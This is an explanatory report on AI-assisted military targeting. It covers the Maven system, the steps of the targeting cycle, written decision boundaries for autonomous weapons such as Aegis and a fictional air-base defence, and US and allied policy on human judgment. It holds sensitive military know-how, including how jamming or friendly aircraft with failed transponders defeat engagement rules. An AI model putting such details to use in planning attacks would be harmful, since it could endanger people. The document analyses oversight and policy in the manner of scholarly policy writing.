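# Decision Boundaries and Validation for AI in High-Tempo Military Operations

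## How AI speeds up the choice of targets

Military targeting is how armed forces decide what to attack, in what order and with which weapons. Most of it is staff work. Analysts search images and intercepted signals for enemy equipment, other officers check that each proposed target has been correctly identified and can lawfully be attacked, and a commander approves or rejects it. Over the past decade, several countries have used artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) cites Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and the best-known American example, Maven Smart System.

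Militaries use AI in targeting to increase tempo, the rate at which a force moves from detecting something to acting on it. A missile launcher that stays in one place for half an hour will be gone before a staff that needs a day can approve a strike. Software shortens the search for targets, but it can also propose them faster than people can check them one by one.

Maven grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over soon afterwards. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, reports more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and estimates roughly 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Every US regional command now uses the system, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus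 on Maven* (2026), and in March 2026 the deputy defense secretary moved to give it a permanent place in the budget.

### One target, step by step

Suppose a drone films a missile launcher parked beside a row of warehouses. The targeting doctrine of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) sets out what should happen between that image and a strike. Its cycle has six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, choice of weapons, the commander's decision, the attack, and damage assessment. Staffs may work on several phases at once.

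Someone first has to notice the launcher. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Maven's computer-vision models, programs trained to recognize objects in images, search live drone and satellite video and draw a yellow box around anything they classify as a potential target. Maven shows these detections on a map with radar tracks, signals intelligence and other feeds. The version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Combining these sources may save more time than automatic detection does. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, said that people in his line of work used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it.

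A yellow box marks only the model's guess, and the supposed launcher could be a decoy or an ordinary truck. The models' performance also varies with conditions. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) cites soldiers who said they had watched an algorithm get worse as the weather changed. An analyst therefore accepts or corrects the label. Before an attack, the force also needs positive identification, which is the required degree of certainty that an object is the intended lawful target. Staff establish it from the object's appearance, its electronic emissions and similar evidence. Moving a detection into the queue for a possible strike takes much less effort. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, did it with three mouse clicks in a demonstration quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*.

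The next step is target development. Staff open an electronic folder on the launcher and record what it does, its exact location, how long it is likely to stay there and which part of it a weapon should hit. Intelligence agencies can vet a target if the commander sees a high risk that analysts have misread it or that it also serves civilians. The Joint Chiefs make this vetting optional because the agencies could not keep up if every target needed it. The commander does not have to follow the agencies' conclusion.

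Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, help with this part of the work. An analyst can question the system in ordinary English. A former chief technology officer for Maven said the models can take in thousands of detections and pick out patterns over time. Anthropic's Claude did this work in early 2026. During the war with Iran, it sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders, according to sources quoted in Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. After a dispute over limits on the model's use, the Pentagon told its vendors to remove Claude from their defense work, and Anthropic went to court.

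The launcher then reaches target validation, which confirms that a proposed target is lawful, meets the commander's objectives and is based on current information. A board usually does this for planned attacks, comparing the folder with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may use force). Hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites belong on a separate no-strike list. A board can judge only what the folder contains, and bad information probably reached the commander who approved the February 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran.

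Maven then compares the aircraft and artillery within reach and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. For each weapon under consideration, trained staff estimate the harm to the people and buildings nearby, here the warehouses and anyone inside them. The commander takes the estimate into account, but the Joint Chiefs rule out a decision by numbers alone. Military lawyers advise throughout, and when the expected harm exceeds a set level, the case goes up to the defense secretary or the president.

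Public accounts show little use of AI for legal review or for estimating civilian harm. Palantir's list of Maven's six basic capabilities, which is not exhaustive, includes neither task, although Maven's map does show where civilians live. Finding, sorting and matching have become much faster, but the judgments between those steps still take about as long as a person needs to make them.

The commander approves, changes or rejects the strike. After approval, Maven can send the target data and the fire order directly to the computers that control Army artillery, so soldiers don't have to retype them. Staff then watch the result on the same video feeds, record the damage and decide whether to attack again.

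### Planned targets and fleeting ones

How long this takes depends on when the launcher was found. Deliberate targeting covers targets planners know about in advance. For air strikes, it follows a 72-hour timetable that dates from the Vietnam War. Staff spend about 24 hours developing and ranking targets and 30 hours matching them to weapons and aircraft, with some overlap. They then spend 6 hours writing the order that tells each crew where to fly. Much of the target list is still kept in spreadsheets and slides, and different headquarters end up with different versions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could shorten this timetable considerably, and they see access to the data as a bigger obstacle than the software.

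Dynamic targeting handles targets that appear, move or become urgent during operations. At a briefing transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described the typical case, in which a pilot takes off with one target and receives another in flight because new intelligence has come in. The steps of dynamic targeting are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The process still includes positive identification, in the "fix" step, and validation, at the start of the "target" step.

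The targeting steps are shorter for dynamic targets. The Joint Chiefs ask for the same general standard of care in deliberate and dynamic targeting, but accept less detail about a dynamic target so long as the intelligence meets the operational and legal requirements for an attack. If the aircraft that finds the launcher can also destroy it, the strike may need very little coordination or approval. Planners can prepare by agreeing beforehand which kinds of target matter most and how much risk the commander will accept, but they cannot examine the particular launcher and warehouses in advance.

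### Advice, approval and supervision

Maven is a decision support system, meaning software that detects, ranks or recommends and leaves the action to a person. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The American Patriot and Aegis air defense systems have had such a mode since the 1980s. Once an operator switches it on, they can fire on incoming missiles and aircraft automatically. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, described the distinction as one between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling" it. The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

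An AI targeting system can operate under human approval or human supervision. Under approval, often called having a human "in the loop," the system acts only if a person says yes. Under supervision, or a human "on the loop," it acts unless a person stops it. The two arrangements look much alike while the operator is alert and has time. When the operator is slow, overloaded or cut off, a system that needs approval holds its fire and the enemy launcher drives away, whereas a supervised system fires anyway.

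Officials say that Maven leaves the approval of targets to humans. Hegseth told the Senate that AI was not making lethal decisions, and the admiral who commands CENTCOM has said that humans will always make the final choice to shoot. But the human's part can be small. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports that, according to Palantir representatives, parts of the platform can run automatically, so that an operator approves a target and the software makes every other connection from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier did so from a phone or tablet.

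In that arrangement, one tap on a screen separates a decision support system from something very close to an autonomous weapon. It matters a great deal whether the tap follows a real review, in which a person with the ability to reject an individual output examines it before action is taken. A hurried operator may simply accept the machine's output, a tendency known as automation bias. Even if Hegseth's statement is true, it does not establish how much judgment went into each approval.

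### How fast the process has become

The most quoted figure comes from exercises. Probasco, who interviewed members of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. This is a think tank's finding, not an official statistic, and it probably overstates the reduction in staff. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) counted 1,966 people on March 21, 2003 in the entire air operations center, which ran the whole air war, including refueling, airspace control and rescue. The "2,000" looks like the center's full headcount, in which case far fewer people did the work that the 20 Maven users now do.

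The figures for Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026, are mostly official. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, as Defense One (2026) reported from CENTCOM's fact sheets. Much of that day's target list must have existed before the war, because General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the opening strikes were the product of months and in some cases years of planning (IANS, *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*). CENTCOM's total after 48 hours supports this, since it implies a far slower second day (WDEF, *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*). CSIS therefore gives the Maven software too much credit when it says Maven helped and calls the first day's total ten times what was possible before it.

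Stanley stated in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to deliver more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. This is the firmest official link between AI and a specific number of strikes. CENTCOM has confirmed that it uses AI tools but has not named Maven. The journalist Katrina Manson, whose reporting does name Maven, said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first day's thousand targets were not necessarily due to AI.

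The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) reports over 13,000 targets struck in the full 38 days, or about 340 a day. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) had already given the same figure on April 6. The official count is of targets, though people often repeat it as 13,000 strikes. According to LatestLY, Caine said that more than 4,000 of the targets were dynamic. That is a little over 100 dynamic targets a day, compared with 28 a day in the 2003 Air Force record, though the older figure counts missions and excludes close support of ground troops.

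The number of strikes is a poor measure of what AI has changed, because a military can carry out many strikes without it. In 30 days of 2003, the coalition hit about 19,900 aimpoints with no system like Maven, though a single target can have several aimpoints, and about 15,600 of them fell under close air support or patrols over assigned areas, where crews did not work from a list of fixed targets. The case for AI's effect is stronger in the work of preparing each target, especially in dynamic targeting, where nobody has had months to prepare. General Michael Kurilla, who led CENTCOM until 2025, says his command built a system able to handle more than 1,000 dynamic targets every 24 hours. If he is right, the campaign used on average about a tenth of that capacity.

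Probasco reports that Army leaders have hoped for much more, with a goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. This is a goal, not a measured result. If a cell of 20 people split the work, with one person making each decision, they would have 72 seconds per decision, which is enough time to reject an obvious mistake but not to consult a lawyer.

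A force that wants to work at this rate has to set its decision boundary in advance. This is the stated rule that separates what an AI system may do on its own, what needs a human decision, and what the system may not do at all. The force also has to know what its validation shows about both the target and the model that detected it, since a model can pass its tests and still be wrong about a particular launcher. Finally, it has to state when, if ever, someone may act on an output that no person has reviewed.

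## What a decision boundary is and how one is written

A decision boundary is the rule that sets what an AI system may do without a human decision. It should be specific enough that two officers on different shifts would apply it the same way.

### The parts of the rule

A complete boundary has seven parts. The permitted action should be something an observer could see happen, such as aiming a gun or firing one interceptor. "Support air defense" is too vague to obey or break. The action also needs a limit on quantity, because permission to fire at one drone would otherwise extend to forty.

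The class of target is harder to define, especially for groups. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, describes in a paper for the think tank CNAS (2021) munitions that release several smaller ones over a group of targets a person has chosen, with each smaller munition picking its own target. That works while the group stays together. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. American policy lets an operator select a particular formation of tanks, but it leaves unclear whether the drones may then hunt them one by one. A boundary can settle this in advance, for instance by permitting attacks only on tanks within a kilometer of the formation's last reported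 position.

The area and the period limit how much harm a mistake can do. Deveraux's US Army War College study, *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), proposes a planning checklist that includes flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. The required inputs are the data the system must have before it acts, with a limit on how old the data can be. The responsible person holds a named post and can switch the permission on and off. Deveraux would give this authority to a division or joint task force for weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, and to a brigade or even a battalion for less controversial ones.

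The remaining part is the failure clause, which determines what the system does when a condition stops holding or the link to its operator drops. The system can hold fire, return to base, destroy itself or continue its mission. The US Department of Defense sets out its policy on autonomy in weapons in *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023). As Deveraux reads it, a weapon that can't finish its mission within its limits must get new instructions from a person, and if it can't reach one, it must return to base or destroy itself. Deveraux points out that this is a real burden for units whose communications the enemy is jamming.

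Software that only makes recommendations needs a decision boundary too. An article for The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, proposes that Australia publish a matrix of five targeting phases, three tempos and three roles for AI, with a standard for each combination. The article doesn't fill in any of the 45 standards, but it offers sample procedures for units to try, including one that requires a second officer to approve AI-recommended strikes above a set level of expected harm.

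### Four things people confuse it with

In machine learning, "decision boundary" has a different meaning. It is the line a classifier draws between categories, such as images of a "truck" and images of a "missile launcher." Training produces this line from data, and no commander approves it. The line determines only what the software calls an object, so two armies could use the same classifier under completely different rules for what anyone may do about that object.

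A confidence threshold is closer to a decision boundary because it affects action. For example, a force might set its software to ignore any detection scored below 0.9. But a threshold is at most one of the inputs a boundary requires. A score of 0.95 doesn't establish whether the system may fire over a town or who can stop it, and the score may be badly calibrated.

Rules of engagement, such as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement* (2005) for US operations worldwide, apply whether the weapon is a rifle or a missile battery. A decision boundary operates within those rules and divides decisions between people and machines. It can require a person to decide whether to take a shot that the rules allow, but it can't authorize a shot that they forbid.

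A level of autonomy, such as "human on the loop," describes how a person and a machine share control. One weapon can operate at several levels. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator in practice still decides whether to attack each target. A decision boundary records which level the users have chosen, and it can set different levels for different targets on the same night.

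### How Aegis decides what to fire on

Defensive weapons have operated under written boundaries for decades. The most detailed public account is in Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, which describes Aegis, the system that links the radar and weapons on more than 80 US Navy warships. For the book, Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training center and interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch.

The rules for Aegis are short programs that the Navy calls doctrine statements. Months before a deployment, a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors uses intelligence about the region to draft them. The captain approves them. A ship bound for the Persian Gulf may carry different statements from one bound for the western Pacific, because Iranian and Chinese missiles behave differently.

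The Navy does not publish the statements, but an invented one can show how they work. Suppose a captain allows automatic fire at any object that is

- flying faster than 900 kilometers an hour,
- below 30 meters,
- on a bearing between 40 and 120 degrees from the ship, where the hostile coast lies,
- closing on the ship, and
- sending no reply to an identification signal.

The radar picks up an object and opens a "track," a running record of its position and movement. The computer compares the track with every active statement. This statement's speed test rules out helicopters and light aircraft, its altitude test rules out airliners in normal flight, and its bearing test rules out anything coming from the open sea. The identification check depends on transponders, radio devices that transmit an aircraft's identity. As Forces News explains, civilian aircraft broadcast theirs, while military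 aircraft answer a coded challenge called identification friend or foe (IFF). If the object fails any test, the statement does not apply to it.

If it passes them all, the next step depends on the setting the captain has attached to the statement. In Manual, sailors do everything themselves. In Semi-Auto, the computer works out part of the firing solution and a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the preparation, but a person still has to act before a missile launches. Auto-Special is the only setting in which Aegis fires unless someone stops it. In a simulation Scharre watched, a manual shot took well under a minute, a Semi-Auto shot took less than half as long, and an Auto-Special shot took a few seconds.

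A captain can combine these settings, for example by using Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which leave less time to respond. Galluch told Scharre that manual control works well against one or two threats. But the watch is only ten or twelve people, and they can miss a missile if they are also directing fighters and shooting at patrol boats. Captains therefore keep a package of statements ready for mass attacks and otherwise may sail for months with none active.

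Two physical controls back up the software. No current reaches the launchers unless a key is turned to green, regardless of the computer's output. When a ship arrives in a region, the crew leaves the key on red and tests the statements against real traffic to see whether anything harmless would trigger them. In the simulation, the officer turned the key to green only for the shot and straight back to red afterward, even in Auto-Special. The crew could also destroy the missile in flight.

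Only the captain, or a watch officer to whom the captain has delegated this authority in writing, can activate a statement. Aegis therefore has nearly every part of a boundary. However, the invented statement lacks a condition that checks whether its inputs are working. An enemy missile meets the "no reply" condition, but so does a friendly jet when the ship's receiver is broken.

### Shorter ranges and shorter rules

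The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship against threats that get past the ship's missiles. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists it with Aegis among the weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot. In automatic mode, it searches for threats, selects one, fires, and assesses whether it has killed the target. In manual mode, it recommends firing and an operator fires. NAVSEA, the Navy's engineering command for ships, says such guns are made to respond faster than humans can react.

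The boundary for a Phalanx can be much simpler than the one for Aegis because the gun's physical limits restrict the harm it can do. Its range is short, and the National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives its magazine as five bursts. A wrong decision can still kill a pilot who flies too close, but the gun can't hit distant targets. The original version worked entirely on its own. Later versions connect to the ship's wider combat system and can use information from other sensors.

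Active protection systems do the same job for tanks and other armored vehicles, detecting an incoming rocket and intercepting it just before it hits. A rocket fired from 200 meters away arrives in about a second, so there is no time for a person to approve each shot. In the US Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre describes the human role as switching the mode on, supervising it and being able to switch it off. Supervision can't change the response to a single rocket, because the engagement is over before the crew knows about it. The decision that matters is when to switch the system on, and a sensible rule would take account of soldiers walking beside the vehicle, whom the interceptor could injure.

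Ukrainian attack drones have a very different boundary. The pilot picks out a target on the video feed and locks onto it, and software now keeps the drone flying toward it after the radio link fails, as the Kyiv Independent describes. Jamming often cuts the link in the last part of the flight, when the drone is low and close to the enemy. The technique came into large-scale use on short-range drones in 2025 and on longer-range ones in 2026, according to Trench Art. A pilot told Reuters in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) that a 20-kilometer strike on what looked like a Russian tank would have been impossible without the software.

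Here the class of target is the one object the pilot chose, and the period is the rest of the flight. Unlike the usual failure clause, this one has the drone continue if it loses contact. That is defensible if the drone stays locked on its target, but the lock can fail. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* cites footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armored vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. If a group of civilians had been there instead, nobody could have called the drone back.

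Sources disagree on whether any drone in this war also chooses its own targets. Just Security treats Russia's V2U as an autonomous weapon, relying on Ukrainian intelligence. The developers, soldiers and analysts interviewed in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* say that neither side has combined navigation, search, target selection and attack in one working weapon. A Ukrainian officer adds that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that good pilots could see, which is a practical reason to leave the choice of target with the pilot.

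### A boundary for a fictional air base

Suppose an air base installs Gatehouse, a fictional system of radar, thermal cameras and small interceptor missiles, to stop attack drones at night. The base commander might sign the following boundary.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Permitted action | Without approval, Gatehouse may track aircraft, aim cameras and launchers, send a scout drone to look at an object, and post locations on the army's shared map. If every condition below holds, it may also fire up to two interceptors at one target and eight in any hour. Firing at any other uncrewed aircraft needs the duty officer's decision. Gatehouse may never fire at a crewed aircraft or at anything on the ground. |
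| Class of target | An uncrewed aircraft below 300 meters, flying at 100 to 220 kilometers an hour on a course that will cross the base fence within two minutes, and sending no civil or military identification reply. |
| Area | Within 8 kilometers of the control tower, except over the town to the south. |
| Period | 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., for one night at a time. |
| Required inputs | A continuous radar track of at least five seconds, a thermal image that the software classifies as an attack drone, and an identification receiver that has passed its self-test in the past ten minutes. |
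| Responsible person | The base commander approves the rule each day. The duty officer switches automatic fire on, watches it and can stop it. |
| Failure | If an input is missing or out of date, or the duty officer's console loses contact for ten seconds, Gatehouse stops firing on its own, keeps tracking and sounds an alarm. Only the duty officer may switch automatic fire back on. Any case this rule does not describe needs the duty officer's decision. |

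**An airliner off course.** An airliner at cruising height fails the altitude, speed and identification tests, so Gatehouse does not fire on it, even if the duty officer is asleep. The margin is smaller if the airliner has lost electrical power and is gliding low toward the base's runway without a working transponder. At 250 kilometers an hour, it is only 30 above the maximum speed for automatic fire. The thermal image should still show an airliner, and the ban on firing at crewed aircraft applies to both the duty officer and the software. The boundary needs no new clause for this case, though the commander might want a wider speed margin.

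An identification reply protects an aircraft only if it stays linked to that aircraft's track. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. *Army of None* recounts that the airliner was on its normal route with its transponder working, but the crew confused it with an Iranian fighter that took off from the same airport at about the same time.

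Suppose a friendly helicopter with a failed transponder returns to the base at 150 kilometers an hour and an altitude of 200 meters. It meets every radar and radio test for engagement. The self-test doesn't catch the problem, because the base's receiver is working. Only the thermal image can prevent the system from firing two interceptors at the crew, and a helicopter seen head-on through fog may be hard to recognize.

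The boundary as written treats silence as a sign of hostility, so this case needs a new clause. The commander could ban automatic fire in the lanes that friendly aircraft use to land, and require the duty officer to switch it off everywhere when an aircraft is overdue or out of radio contact. But an enemy who discovers the lanes will send drones down them, so a person has to be ready to approve shots there.

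The fault can also be on the defender's side. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman, and narrowly missed a second one. The crew had mistaken the jet for a Houthi cruise missile. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF was not working and the sailors on watch didn't know it. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the same Navy investigation, reports that the strike group had left such failures essentially unaddressed for weeks.

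Gatehouse's self-test is meant to catch this kind of failure, but it might have missed the one on Gettysburg. The faults there were intermittent and included out-of-date IFF information on the displays, which a receiver can produce while passing a test of its own circuits. A better clause would test the whole chain by requiring a challenge to a friendly aircraft whose position the base already knows and a check that the reply appears on the correct track.

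If the duty officer's console loses its data link, the failure clause stops automatic fire after ten seconds. In that time a drone at the top of the speed range covers about 600 meters. An enemy who can jam the link can therefore switch off the automatic defense. Some commanders would accept that, while others would let automatic fire continue for a few minutes during an attack already under way, subject to the eight-shot limit. Either choice is reasonable if the commander makes it beforehand.

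The clause covers the launchers but not an interceptor already in the air. An Aegis crew can destroy its missile in flight, but only while the link works. The boundary needs another line, perhaps one requiring an interceptor that loses contact to destroy itself before it reaches the town.

**Permitted steps can add up to an attack.** Gatehouse traces a drone's path back to a farm 15 kilometers away. Its scout films two trucks there, and Gatehouse posts the farm on the shared map as a confirmed launch site. A separate artillery system, which has standing permission to fire on confirmed launch sites in that district, then shells the farm. Gatehouse has never fired at the ground, and both systems have kept to their boundaries, but no person decided to attack the farm.

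No clause in the table prevents this. People usually think about autonomous weapons one at a time, so they miss it too. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that software that selects targets and directs other weapons should count as a weapon system itself. They would include any military software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would cover the farm case, but read literally it might also cover the program that schedules fuel trucks. A clause about results is easier to apply: no location from Gatehouse may reach a weapon until a named officer has examined it and accepted it as a target. The artillery system needs a matching clause stating that a label from another machine never counts as confirmation.

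### Can designers settle it in advance?

Writing a boundary moves much of the human decision to a time before any target appears. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that most of the control belongs at this earlier stage. In his example, soldiers who have received a report linking a threat to a white van see a white van, and have to judge it by its movements, the time of day and its distance from known threats. Engineers can build these cues into a model if they are regular enough to guide a soldier. If the soldier is instead relying on a hunch, under stress and short of sleep, the hunch is a poor safeguard.

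In either case, someone has to decide how many harmless vans the force will risk hitting to stop a dangerous one. Santoro thinks this choice belongs to the people who write doctrine and answer for it, and that leaving it to each soldier produces inconsistent results. Operators would still watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, but they would not be the main check on individual shots. Deveraux similarly argues that people always control an autonomous weapon because they design it, give it a mission and choose when and where to use it.

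The Gettysburg case gives this view some support. The Navy's investigators blamed the captain's decision to shoot, so a person was in control, but that did not prevent the mistake. Calls to cease fire were unheard or ignored.

The usual reply is that designers can't foresee every case. Santoro answers that a situation too strange for a model trained on extensive data is probably too strange for one exhausted operator. This is a good answer if the model and the operator have the same information, as Santoro assumes, but often they don't. The control tower can telephone Gatehouse's duty officer to say that a helicopter with a dead transponder is five minutes out. The officer then only needs to be able to switch off automatic fire, even if the software is better at recognizing helicopters.

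*Army of None* also argues that a person who misjudges a case may be replaced by one who judges it correctly, but every copy of a program keeps making the same mistake. Scharre would therefore ask how much damage a system could do before a person next has a chance to stop it, rather than whether it makes fewer errors than people on average. By that test, a system with eight interceptors and an alert duty officer is a modest risk, and an unattended system with a full magazine is a larger one.

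Who designs the rules also matters. In 2003 Patriot operators chose from a handful of modes whose rules other people had written years before. An Aegis captain approves the rules, tests them in the waters where the ship will fight and decides when to activate them. Santoro's argument is much stronger for Aegis, where design continues until shortly before use.

Even then, the rules will miss some cases. The last line of Gatehouse's boundary sends anything it does not describe to the duty officer, which covers surprises that look unusual. It does not catch the silent helicopter, which on radar looks exactly like the drone the rule describes. Base staff would have to find that case the way Aegis crews look for theirs, by running the rules against real traffic with the weapons locked and rewriting them whenever a friendly aircraft qualifies as a target.

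## What policy means by human judgment over the use of force

A commander who writes a boundary like Gatehouse's also has to follow national policy on autonomous weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, sets American policy. Its central requirement is that the design of any weapon with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions leave the people who command and operate it room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force.

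The sentence is a requirement for how weapons are designed. It does not require a person to approve every shot, though people often read it that way. A commander can exercise judgment hours before an attack by choosing the weapon, the area and the time. The directive's glossary defines ordinary words such as "operator" but not "appropriate", so the phrase on its own forbids very little. American officials have defended this omission at the United Nations on the grounds that no single level of judgment suits every weapon. They have a point, since there is no time to approve each shot from a gun that stops incoming missiles, but there is time to approve a planned air strike.

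The directive's rules on testing and design are more demanding. The U.S. Department of Defense requires realistic tests, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, to show that a weapon works as expected. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get new input from an operator before it continues. The text doesn't require the weapon to return to base or destroy itself, so it is looser than Deveraux's reading. The controls must show trained operators the state of the system and give them a clear way to switch its functions on and off. This requirement should prevent cases like that of USS Gettysburg, whose crew didn't know that the ship's identification equipment had failed.

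The directive allows for some mistakes. It calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, so a weapon that never fires would not meet the requirement. It gives no figure for an acceptable level. It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so the department evidently considered that work unfinished in 2023.

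### Which weapons need senior approval

A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The first review covers the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal opinion. At the second, the officials must confirm that the tests, training and full legal review have taken place. An approved weapon must go through the process again if its algorithms, targets, missions or operating environment change substantially.

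The U.S. Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from this senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. They may select only equipment as targets.
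- Supervised autonomous weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels in the same way.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

A Ukrainian-style drone that homes in on the tank its pilot chose would fall into the first group. Aegis on its automatic setting and the Phalanx gun fit the second. All of them still need testing and a legal review, and their designs must allow for human judgment.

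Gatehouse would also qualify, because it defends a staffed base, fires only at uncrewed aircraft and has a duty officer who can stop it. However, a weapon counts as supervised only if its operator can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, even when the weapon malfunctions. One option for Gatehouse was to let automatic fire continue for a few minutes after the officer's console loses contact. Nobody could intervene during those minutes, so the exemption might no longer apply. Under the directive, commanders need specific approval to modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions, so the base commander probably couldn't make that change alone.

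In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if any one of the four officials involved requests it. The waiver removes the two approvals but leaves the testing rules in place. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The requirement carries over to any later version of the directive, but it applies only to waivers. If a new directive exempted more weapons from review, those weapons would not need waivers, so the Pentagon would not have to report them under Section 1061.

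### The same munition under four policies

Britain uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight" in JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules for dependable AI, which cover AI across defense, not only in weapons. A 2022 British statement called it unacceptable for a weapon to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement." The government accepts that such involvement can include limits that people set before the attack.

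Australia has described to the UN a "system of control" that runs from legal review and testing through training to rules of engagement, but it has not yet settled how much human involvement an attack needs. The matrix proposed in The Cove has 45 standards that still need to be written.

In UN debates, campaigners and many governments prefer "meaningful human control," a phrase that the British organization Article 36 put forward in 2013. States have never agreed on a definition. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed fairly strict limits on autonomous weapons. These would keep the weapons away from civilians, restrict the area and duration of their use, require that people can intervene and switch them off, and ban any that target people.

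American diplomats have objected to the word "control." In 2016 they argued that an operator could control every part of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, by reflexively pressing a button whenever the weapon recommended a strike. This is a good objection, and it applies equally to an American operator who approves a target with one tap on a phone.

To see how the four positions differ, suppose a brigade wants to fly a munition over a 100-square-kilometer valley for two hours. The munition will attack any missile launcher it recognizes. Enemy jamming will prevent anyone from contacting it after launch. The valley contains two villages.

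| Position | What it would forbid |
|---|---|
| United States | Fielding the munition without both senior approvals or a waiver, or using it outside the conditions of its approval. "Any missile launcher" is a class of targets, so the munition is autonomous, and no exemption fits. Once it has approval, the brigade may launch it within the law of war. |
| Britain | Launching it without human involvement suited to this valley. Limits on area and time might be enough, but a commander with no recent information about the villages would struggle to defend the decision. |
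| Australia | Using a munition that fails its legal review. Australia has not settled whether the lost link alone would rule it out. |
| Meaningful human control, on the Red Cross's terms | The launch itself, because civilians are present and nobody can call the munition back. |

A government with a looser idea of meaningful control could still approve the launch, for instance if it thought an operator who understood the munition and the valley had enough control. In practice, the choice between "judgment" and "control" matters less than whether a policy sets conditions that no official can waive. The American directive sets few such conditions for the weapon itself.

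### Software that only recommends targets

Maven falls outside the U.S. Department of Defense directive, which excludes cyber tools, unarmed platforms, mines and any system that is not a weapon system. Software that detects and ranks targets for a headquarters is not a weapon system, even if a strike follows within minutes.

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon lists functions such as pointing out potential targets to an operator and ranking those already selected. Oddly, the directive requires realistic testing against enemy countermeasures if a detection model is built into an armed drone, but not if the same model runs on a server and marks potential targets with yellow boxes on a map.

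Drawing the line there is defensible, because a weapons policy can't sensibly cover every database a staff uses, and the person who picks the target is supposed to supply the judgment. But the directive sets no minimum for how long that person must look or what evidence they must see. A weapon remains semi-autonomous as long as an operator controls the selection of its target, even if the operator accepts a hundred software recommendations in a shift without examining any of them.

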